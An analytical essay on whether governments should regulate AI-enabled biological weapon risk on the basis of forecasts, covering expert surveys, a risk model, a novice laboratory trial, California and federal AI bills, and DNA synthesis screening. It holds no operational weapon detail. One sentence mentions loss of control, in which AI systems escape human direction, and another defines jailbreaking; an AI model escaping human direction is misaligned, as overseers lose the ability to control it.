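The argument for acting before there is direct evidence has four premises. AI's biological capabilities are improving predictably, so people can foresee a danger. The harm could be very large. Policy takes years to put in place. Early measures impose little burden, so a false alarm would not matter much. If all four are true, a government has good reason to act on a forecast, because it would risk only some wasted effort and would probably act too late if it waited for proof.

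### Are capabilities improving predictably?

Amodei's forecast of July 2023 is the best known and one of the hardest to score, because he gave a date but no probability. He told senators there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would be able to supply all the steps towards a weapon, including those it could not yet supply. If he meant 20%, he thought there was an 80% chance that this would not happen. He later called the risks "likely", which implies a probability above 50%.

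Amodei was right about the direction of progress, since by mid-2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could still rule out that its newest model would help a novice make a weapon. But the two-year end of his range looks too early. In a trial in the summer of 2025, novices with LLMs completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. His forecast applied only if safeguards were missing, and the trial came fairly close to that condition because participants used the models without their safety classifiers.

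It is unresolved whether the forecast had come true by July 2026, three years after it was made. By then Anthropic thought one of its models had probably crossed the company's threshold for help with known weapons. But this was a company's judgement about its own product, and nobody had repeated the laboratory trial with a model that capable.

Other forecasters gave numbers, which makes their forecasts easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

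In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than the median forecast.

The survey probably shouldn't be read as showing that the risk of an epidemic was five times as high once o3 had passed the test, although that is its literal implication. When people who think a feat is many years away are told to assume it has happened, they imagine a world in which AI has advanced in many other ways too. But o3 had only done very well on a written test of troubleshooting.

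A second survey supports this interpretation. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a 2026 report from the same institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test but before the laboratory trial's results were known. The respondents' median estimate for a similar kind of disaster was 0.3%, the same as the old baseline, rather than 1.5%. The panels were different, and the later one may have taken account of safeguards that companies had since added. Still, the jump to 1.5% poorly predicted what such people would believe once the condition was met.

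Parry and colleagues also asked the panel to predict the trial's main result.

| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| Whole panel (77) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Virologists did worst, mainly because they expected nearly a third of novices to succeed without any AI. People who do such work every day may forget how hard it was to learn. The virologists also expected LLMs to raise the success rate by only about a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is weak evidence that virologists are bad forecasters in general.

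Experts therefore expected models to acquire knowledge later than they did, and overestimated what novices would do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general "evaluation gap", in which test performance does not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. It also says that progress could plausibly slow, continue steadily or accelerate dramatically before 2030.

Capabilities have improved quickly, but not predictably. That supports some early action, because people who can't tell when a danger will arrive have reason to prepare before they are sure. But this is a weaker reason than a reliable date would be, and it does not establish how strict a government's preparations should be.

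The debate had lacked an advance statement of which results would change people's minds, and the second survey provided one. Parry and colleagues asked the panel to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group. The median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak then rose to 0.7%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the real result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision was reasonable because the trial had so little statistical power.

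### How large could the harm be?

Past attacks are a poor guide to the worst case. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. The average epidemic kills about 300,000 people, and COVID-19 killed about 15 million. No terrorist is known to have caused an epidemic on that scale, so an estimate of the danger has to come from a model.

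Righetti built a forecast for a single threat, an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths caused by an attacker working alone or in a group of up to five, without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. Righetti estimated how many people have the money and education to try, how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of those would also succeed outside one, and how many would make the attempt in a given year. The arrows below show what changes in a scenario with much more helpful AI.

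| Group | People | Could make a virus in a laboratory | Would also succeed in the real world | Would try each year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates and laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 67% | 0.3 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 26% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 26% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

(Righetti's own tables label the real-world column as the share whom somebody would stop, but the definition and the results fit only if it is the share who would succeed.)

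For science graduates today, the calculation starts with

20 million × 1% × 26% = 52,000

people who could carry out an attack. Multiplying by 0.03 per million gives about one capable attacker every 640 years. Righetti puts the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic at about 20%, which makes the annual risk from this group about 0.03%. Adding the other two groups brings the total to about 0.16%.

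Righetti's published results come from simulations that repeatedly draw a random value for each input and multiply the values together. The ranges contain 90% of the simulated results.

| | Today | With much more helpful AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | About 1% (0.15% to 13%) |
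| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The middle values do not multiply exactly. Righetti assumes about 2.5 million deaths if an attack becomes an epidemic, and 0.15% of that is 3,750, not 2,000. The main reason seems to be that 2.5 million is closer to a mean than to a median. Righetti uses a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very high death tolls, with a range of 100,000 to 10 million. Such a distribution would have a median of one million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

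"Expected deaths" normally means an average, but 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of the simulated results. If those results are also roughly lognormal, their averages are about four times as high. A government that cares about rare catastrophes should probably use the averages.

The scenario assumes that AI has crossed two thresholds. In a randomised trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a known virus from start to finish. In a planning study, graduates with AI write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on the scale from RAND's 2024 experiment, where internet-only teams averaged about 3.5.

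Righetti then assumes that AI also helps the other two groups, and that people without doctorates become twice as likely to try because they expect to succeed. Neither study would test these assumptions. With the central figures in the first table, raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 11% takes the annual risk to about 0.5%. All the changes together take it to about 1.1%, or to 0.7% without the extra willingness to try. Much of the increase therefore depends on a guess about motive, which Righetti lists among the inputs with the weakest evidence.

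That guess also implies a rate of attempts, which could be checked. Multiplying the number of people in each group by their willingness to try gives two or three attempts a year worldwide, even today, by people who spend at least a month on the project. Almost all of these attempts would fail. Either most go unnoticed, or Righetti has overestimated how many people want to do this.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, Casagrande among them. Their combined medians were slightly less alarming than Righetti's estimates, with annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. In the experts' estimates alone, expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning, so their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Some of their individual ranges also did not overlap.

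Righetti concluded that a risk of this size "demands action, but not overreaction", and compared the right response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars. The model leaves out states and larger groups, so it probably understates the total biological risk from AI that crosses both thresholds. In a further scenario, where AI also helps identify more dangerous viruses, expected deaths are about 50,000 a year.

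### Why does the lack of attacks settle so little?

If the annual risk were 1%, the chance of three years without such an epidemic would be

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 97%

At a risk of 0.15% a year, the chance of three quiet years would be 99.6%. Three quiet years therefore provide almost no evidence about which figure is right. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to about 49%. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of an unbroken run of quiet years would fall to 5% only after nearly 300 years.

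*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes a similar point with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. The successful flights had helped lull engineers into neglecting warnings. But a record without accidents is also what one would expect if the risk were tiny, so it is not evidence of hidden danger.

Failed attempts would be more informative because they should be far more common. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people trying each year roughly doubles, to about five. A rise in arrests or suspicious DNA orders might therefore reveal a growing danger long before an epidemic did, although better detection could produce the same rise.

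### Had AI reached the laboratory threshold by 2025?

The trial by Hong and colleagues measured something close to Righetti's laboratory threshold. The success rate was about 1 percentage point lower with LLMs than without them. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points lower to 6 points higher, and a method better suited to such small counts gives 10 points lower to 7 points higher. Both intervals exclude the ten-point gain that Righetti's scenario requires.

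This comparison is a rough calculation from figures by Righetti and by Hong and colleagues, who did not publish it themselves. The two tests differ in several ways.

| | Righetti's threshold | The 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Science and engineering graduates | Mostly undergraduates, 18% of them from the humanities or other non-science subjects |
| Time | Three months | Eight weeks |
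| Task | One known virus, from start to finish | Separate harmless tasks, some of them simplified |
| Success without AI | About 1% | 6.6% |
| Attack planning | A second study, with its own threshold | Not tested |

The trial's tasks were mostly easier, so a tool that adds fewer than ten points on them would probably not add ten on the harder task. The extra month could change that, because participants with LLMs were further along in most of the steps when the trial ended. But Righetti estimates that only about a third of would-be attackers willing to work for one month would continue for three, so extra time would help few of them.

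The models of mid-2025 had therefore probably not reached the threshold. This doesn't refute Righetti's model, which estimates what would happen if a future system reached it, but not when that might be. Parry and colleagues' panel expected 7% of the LLM group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Unless the internet group did much worse than before, those results would still leave the gap between the groups below ten points. That is reassuring only if these forecasters are better at timing than those who thought no model would beat the virology test until the 2030s.

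### Does policy take years, and are early measures cheap?

Laws are often slow to pass. When Casper and colleagues reviewed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, a Canadian AI bill from 2022 had failed in committee, and a Brazilian one from 2023 had passed only the senate. Executive action can be much faster. President Biden signed his order three months after Amodei's testimony, but President Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. So a government can act quickly if it has to, but what it does may not last.

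The work that laws depend on, such as running trials and building safeguards, also takes time. These delays are a good reason to start early on testing and on systems for screening DNA orders. They are a weaker reason to impose strict limits early, because a government could prepare them in advance and bring them into force when the evidence changed.

Whether early measures are cheap depends on the measure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has crossed both of Righetti's thresholds, and that a duty to test and report would reduce the added risk by 5%. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, so the duty would prevent

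12,000 × 10% × 5% = 60

of them. At the $8.75 million per life that Righetti uses, this is worth about $525 million a year, enough to pay for more than 200 laboratory trials like the one in 2025. The percentages are invented, but they could be several times too high and the duty would still look worthwhile.

By the same calculation, a ban on publishing the weights of advanced models would be worth about $5 billion a year if it removed half of the added risk, but it could easily cost more than that in lost research and competition.

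People who call early measures cheap sometimes include expensive ones. In the first survey, experts thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, the annual risk would be 1.25%, but that safeguards could bring it back to 0.4%. In its key findings, the Forecasting Research Institute attributes the reduction to mandatory screening of DNA orders and measures against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Later in the same summary, it adds that developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private. That is probably the most expensive measure, so the survey does not show that cheap measures alone would have nearly the same effect.

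### Would the argument apply equally to cyberattacks?

Most of the case for acting early on AI-enabled biological weapons would also apply to AI-enabled hacking. AI's hacking abilities have been improving too, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Laws against AI-enabled hacking would be just as slow to pass, and requiring tests of models' hacking abilities would cost no more than requiring tests for biology.

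The evidence on cybersecurity risks was also better. The same report counts them among the risks with robust empirical evidence, while evidence for some other risks comes from modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. It states that criminals and groups associated with governments already use general-purpose AI in their operations, although it is uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more. According to the report, it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still hold people back in biology.

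Biological attacks differ from cyberattacks mainly in how much harm the worst single event could do. Cyberattacks are frequent and most do limited damage, so governments and companies can learn from them and adjust. If the first successful biological attack killed hundreds of thousands of people, they could learn from it only after a catastrophe. This is a good reason to rely more on forecasts for biological attacks than for cyberattacks.

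A large possible harm and slow institutions are not enough to justify ranking biology first, however. That would require comparing the expected harm from different threats, including cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, and Righetti's model covers only one narrow biological threat. The same reasoning would give equal priority to loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. Experts disagree widely about how likely that is, but some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible.

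The argument from forecasts therefore supports testing advanced models for several dangers at once. People who ranked biology as the top danger in 2023 needed a further reason, and their best one was the size of a possible pandemic.

### How much evidence should a rule need?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gave biology as a current example, calling the evidence "limited and contested" even as developers added safeguards as a precaution.

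The dispute over this dilemma intensified in 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence and science. Transformer observed that many of those calling for "evidence-based policy" were sceptical of catastrophic risks, and that they were implying the bill was not based on evidence.

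In September 2024, seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that "highly committal" policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses, because laws passed without a clear understanding might do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing tools such as search engines already allow. The 2023 studies of biological weapons had left out this comparison.

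They wanted governments to take some steps before the evidence arrived. They expected much riskier models soon and wanted an early-warning system, with laboratory tests before release and reports of misuse afterwards. They also proposed a "blueprint" that would set out in advance which policy responses should follow which findings, so that people who disagreed about the future could still agree on what to do if a given result came in.

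Casper and colleagues replied that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from gathering the evidence it demands. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish whatever makes them look bad. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguished substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers work, for instance by making them register models, report risk assessments or protect whistleblowers. They argued that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to adopt process regulation.

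This distinction resolves much of the argument about the 2023 executive order. Bommasani and colleagues objected that no solid evidence supported the computing thresholds for deciding which models the order covered. That would be a serious flaw in a rule that banned models, but if a rule only required reports, a badly placed threshold would mostly cause some unnecessary paperwork, as Casper and colleagues point out. They go too far in calling the downside of such rules practically negligible, since reports can also expose sensitive findings and give false reassurance if the tests behind them are poor. Still, these drawbacks are small compared with those of a ban.

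Other parts of Casper and colleagues' case fit biology less well. They compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation, and note that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that their article did not disclose. The researchers should have disclosed those ties. But tobacco was already killing people when its makers asked for more research, whereas the biological danger from AI was a prediction. The early warnings about the ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also discuss, are a closer parallel because the prediction led scientists to look for the damage.

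Casper and colleagues also expect industry influence to make the published evidence understate AI's risks. In biology, though, AI companies were among the loudest sources of alarm, and Anthropic's unpublished study spread that alarm more than any independent research did. A duty to disclose would have helped whichever way the companies' evidence was biased. Sceptics could have checked whether Anthropic's experts had compared its model with a search engine, and people who feared a cover-up could have seen what other companies had found.

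Both groups wanted more testing and transparency, so they were closer than their language suggests. Bommasani and colleagues mostly called for research into which disclosures to require, while Casper and colleagues wanted governments to start requiring disclosures. Casper and colleagues complained that the proposed blueprint was too vague to act on, but Righetti's thresholds show how to make part of it specific. For example, a government could decide now which safeguards it would require if a trial found that AI raised the share of science graduates who completed a harmless equivalent of the work by ten percentage points.

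Such a rule would need a larger trial than the one Hong and colleagues reported in 2025. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, researchers would need about 160 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point gain. Hong and colleagues had groups of 77 and 76, which gave them about a 50% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

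## Did policy change when the evidence changed?

Neither the federal government nor California had decided in advance which findings would lead to which rules, so judging whether policy followed the evidence means comparing dates and reading the reasons officials gave. Dates alone can mislead, because a rule issued a month after a study may have been in development for years.

### Ten policy steps and the evidence before them

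The table pairs each main policy step from 2024 to 2026 with the latest major evidence at the time. The second column shows which way that evidence pointed, however weakly. "Tighter" covers proposals and recommendations as well as rules.

| Latest evidence | Danger looked | Policy step | Policy moved | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and OpenAI studies, January 2024 | Smaller | DNA screening framework, April 2024 | Tighter | Carrying out the 2023 executive order |
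| The same | Smaller | Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | Looser | No analysis of AI's trajectory; badly targeted |
| Review by Peppin and colleagues, December 2024 | Smaller | Repeal of Executive Order 14110, January 2025 | Looser | Removing barriers to innovation |
| Virology test, April 2025 | Greater | Order on biological research, May 2025 | Looser at first | Risky research on pathogens |
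| Virology test and Claude Opus 4 safeguards, April and May 2025 | Greater | California report, June 2025 | Tighter | Growing evidence, including both of these |
| The same | Greater | US AI Action Plan and EU code of practice, July 2025 | Tighter | Named the risk |
| The same | Greater | California's SB 53, September 2025 | Tighter | Sponsor quoted the California report |
| AI-designed phages, September 2025 | Greater | Senate DNA screening bill, January 2026 | Tighter | Advances in biotechnology |
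| Laboratory trial with novices, February 2026 | Smaller | Federal order on testing AI models, June 2026 | Tighter | Details of the testing not public |
| Anthropic's five cases, September 2026 | Greater | New DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Tighter | Required by the May 2025 order |

Policy moved in the same direction as the latest evidence in seven of the ten rows. Coin tosses would match the evidence at least that often about 17% of the time, so the count only weakly supports a connection. Choosing different rows would also change the count.

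The stated reasons are more informative, because only the two stricter measures in California clearly rested on particular findings about AI and biology. Null results did not lead to looser rules on DNA screening, which was reasonable because screening is useful with or without AI.

### California asked for evidence and then used it

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). He was asking for a forecast rather than proof that existing models were dangerous, so rising test scores could help meet his request even if no trial had found uplift.

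Newsom also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on large systems even when they performed basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a risky setting. No biological study could have answered that objection. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, denied that it lacked an empirical basis and pointed out that AI companies themselves acknowledged rapidly increasing risks.

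Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom was working with the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and other experts on the analysis he wanted. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues published the result in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They wrote that evidence of AI models contributing to CBRN risks from novices had grown even since their March draft. Bommasani had also led the 2024 article that called for strong evidence before strict rules.

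The comparison with March overstates how much of this evidence was new. The report cited OpenAI's "medium" rating for CBRN risk and Anthropic's warning about the successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from February. It also quoted OpenAI's April statement that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices, which repeated what the company had said two months earlier. A warning from Google was about cyberattacks. The main new biological evidence was o3's score on the virology test and Anthropic's conclusion in May that it could no longer rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

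The report also advised policymakers to focus on AI's marginal risk over existing tools, but none of the biological findings it quoted measured that risk. It did place AI-enabled biological attacks among the risks with "unclear but growing evidence". It endorsed no particular bill, and its main recommendations would produce more evidence. They included published safety information, outside testing, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after a model's release.

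Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted several of these ideas. While it awaited Newsom's decision in September 2025, Wiener's office issued a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that quoted the report's statement about growing CBRN evidence in support of the bill. SB 53 required large AI developers to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with redactions, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also protected whistleblowers and let the attorney general seek civil penalties. Newsom signed it at the end of the month, a year after his veto.

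This is the best example of evidence entering policy, but it doesn't show that the evidence was decisive. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safeguards in place and be able to shut a model down, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing and creates no new liability for harm. Newsom might have signed a bill as light as SB 53 in 2024. Wiener already wanted regulation before any of the 2025 results existed, so the results strengthened his argument but didn't change his mind.

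### Washington changed course for other reasons

President Trump repealed Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, as he had promised during his campaign. His administration presented the order as a barrier to innovation. Peppin and colleagues published their sceptical review in December 2024, after Trump had made that promise, so the timing of the repeal looks like a coincidence.

The repeal ended AI companies' duty to report their test results to the government. A month later, OpenAI and Anthropic gave their February warnings about their next models.

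The administration rejected the previous president's way of regulating AI, but it still treated the biological danger as real and kept one of his biological measures, DNA screening, as a goal. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, named DNA screening as a critical safeguard as AI changed the risks, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

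The European Union also published a code of practice for general-purpose AI that July. Signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four kinds of risk, and the code lists CBRN risks first. This goes well beyond the AI Act's brief reference to biology. But the Act, passed in 2024, had called for a code by May 2025, so the code's publication soon after the virology test does not show that European officials were responding to the test.

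American policy on testing AI models tightened again in 2026. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

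The June order came four months after Hong and colleagues reported no significant benefit to novices in the laboratory, so their result is unlikely to have prompted it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the government's decisions depend on biological tests.

### Why did a duty to screen DNA take so long?

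By July 2023 the White House was listing biosecurity among the most significant risks from AI, and three months later AI companies were legally required to report certain tests. Companies that sell DNA had been discussing safeguards for much longer. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the idea of a funding rule to December 2006, when a federal advisory board recommended that government-funded researchers buy only from companies that screened orders. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and did not finish revising it until October 2023.

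That month's executive order turned the idea into a requirement. The framework that followed in 2024 was to require researchers with federal life-science funding to buy from companies that screen orders, starting on 26 April 2025. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives October 2026 as the planned start of a second, stricter stage.

On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that Epstein and colleagues describe as rescinding the framework. The order asked for a replacement with better enforcement within 90 days and, by November 2025, a strategy to cover research without federal funding. The government missed both deadlines. In June 2026, Epstein and colleagues wrote that some academic researchers no longer knew which guidelines applied to them.

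The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* shows that it is considerably stronger than the 2024 framework.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers with federal life-science funding | The same |
| Timetable | First stage April 2025, second October 2026 | In stages, fully in force by October 2027 |
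| How the government knows that suppliers screen | Suppliers vouch for themselves | NIST tests suppliers and their screening software |
| How long suppliers keep records | At least three years | At least eight years |

Researchers who break the new rule can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution. Even so, the full requirement will take effect two and a half years after the first version was due to start.

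Weak evidence does not explain the delay. In a 2024 test described by Epstein and colleagues, researchers ordered potentially dangerous genetic material from 38 companies, and 36 were willing to supply it. The industry's main consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at MIT. In October 2025, another team reported that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening software, and that an update then caught all but 3% of them. These results bear directly on whether screening works, which the chatbot studies did not measure.

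Practical problems explain more of it. In 2006 the advisory board found that scientists did not agree on how to identify dangerous sequences, and companies still found the government's definition ambiguous in 2022. Investigating suspicious orders also means paying expert staff while the price of DNA keeps falling. And because the rule rested on executive orders, a new president could undo it without Congress. Officials can give speeches about bioweapons without solving any of these problems, which is one reason attention to a danger is a poor guide to how much a government is doing about it.

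The new policy still binds only people who receive federal money. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, roughly three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA receive federal funding. Somebody planning an attack may well be among the rest, so the share of customers covered doesn't measure the share of risk covered. Suppliers that serve both groups may choose to screen everyone, but NTI notes that nothing requires them to.

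Closing that gap would take a law. The U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover every company that sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules, and companies that broke them could owe up to $750,000. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) records that a House bill on the same subject went to committee on 31 August.

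In mid-November NTI was urging Congress to merge the two bills and pass the combined bill early in its next term. Neither had become law by early December, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

People disagree about what prompted the Senate bill. Its text gives nine reasons for acting, including foreign competition, scattered government authority and easier DNA synthesis. None mentions AI, though the closest refers to the growing ability to design new sequences. *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* (Evans, Lim and Jeffery, 2026) traces the bill partly to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and describes the basic problem as a lack of accountable oversight. But *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, which Rocco wrote for an advocacy group that works on AI, presents the bill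 as a response to fears that AI is lowering barriers for attackers. Counting the bill as AI policy would make lawmakers look more responsive to evidence about AI than the bill's text supports.

Other governments have also moved slowly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes Britain's 2024 screening guidance as voluntary. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring all sellers to screen, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins do not expect its adoption before 2027.

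### Did AI draw effort away from basic biosecurity?

Some biosecurity researchers think the attention to AI models has been misdirected. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that closing basic gaps in biosecurity would achieve the most for the money. Transformer also reported that the Trump administration had laid off nearly a quarter of the Department of Health and Human Services' staff in 2025, which weakened the agencies that track outbreaks and fund medical research.

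Those cuts are evidence of neglect, but not evidence that attention to AI caused it. The administration that made the cuts had also repealed the main federal order on AI, and there is no sign that the savings went to testing chatbots.

Competition for resources is more plausible at NIST, which houses the government's AI testing institute and must now also set DNA screening standards and test suppliers. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news story, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy as saying that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money.

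The history of DNA screening suggests that fear of AI also helped basic biosecurity. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening from 2006 to 2018 and 18 since 2022. They list AI among the causes, along with the coronavirus pandemic, earlier reconstructions of dangerous viruses and support from industry. Their count exaggerates the progress because it includes letters, announcements and bills that never passed. It is also weak evidence of AI's influence, since only four of the 18 items mention AI in their titles and three came before ChatGPT.

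The 2023 executive order on AI is better evidence, because it made screening a condition of federal research funding nearly 17 years after the advisory board had recommended it. But being part of an AI order also made screening vulnerable to the politics of AI. When Trump repealed the order, the screening framework's legal standing became uncertain, and agencies had not yet produced the technical standards and stress tests the order had called for.

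By 2026, supporters were making a case for screening that did not depend on AI. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with DNA manufacturers and biologists, signed FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter called the evidence about AI's present effect on biosecurity "genuinely mixed" but the trend hard to dispute, and said that people could support screening whatever their view of AI. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed it.

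The signatories had interests of their own. Mandatory screening puts the work on DNA companies rather than AI developers, and it would require the cheaper rivals of DNA companies that already screen to do so too. These interests help to explain why the proposal attracted broader support than strict rules for AI models, though they don't make it a bad proposal.

Fear of AI has led to less action on other parts of biosecurity. Screening cannot help once an outbreak has begun. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, quoted by 王, wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would be useful whether a pandemic was natural or deliberate. According to Axios, an August 2026 RAND report on AI-enabled attacks treated public health preparedness as both a deterrent and a way to respond to an outbreak.
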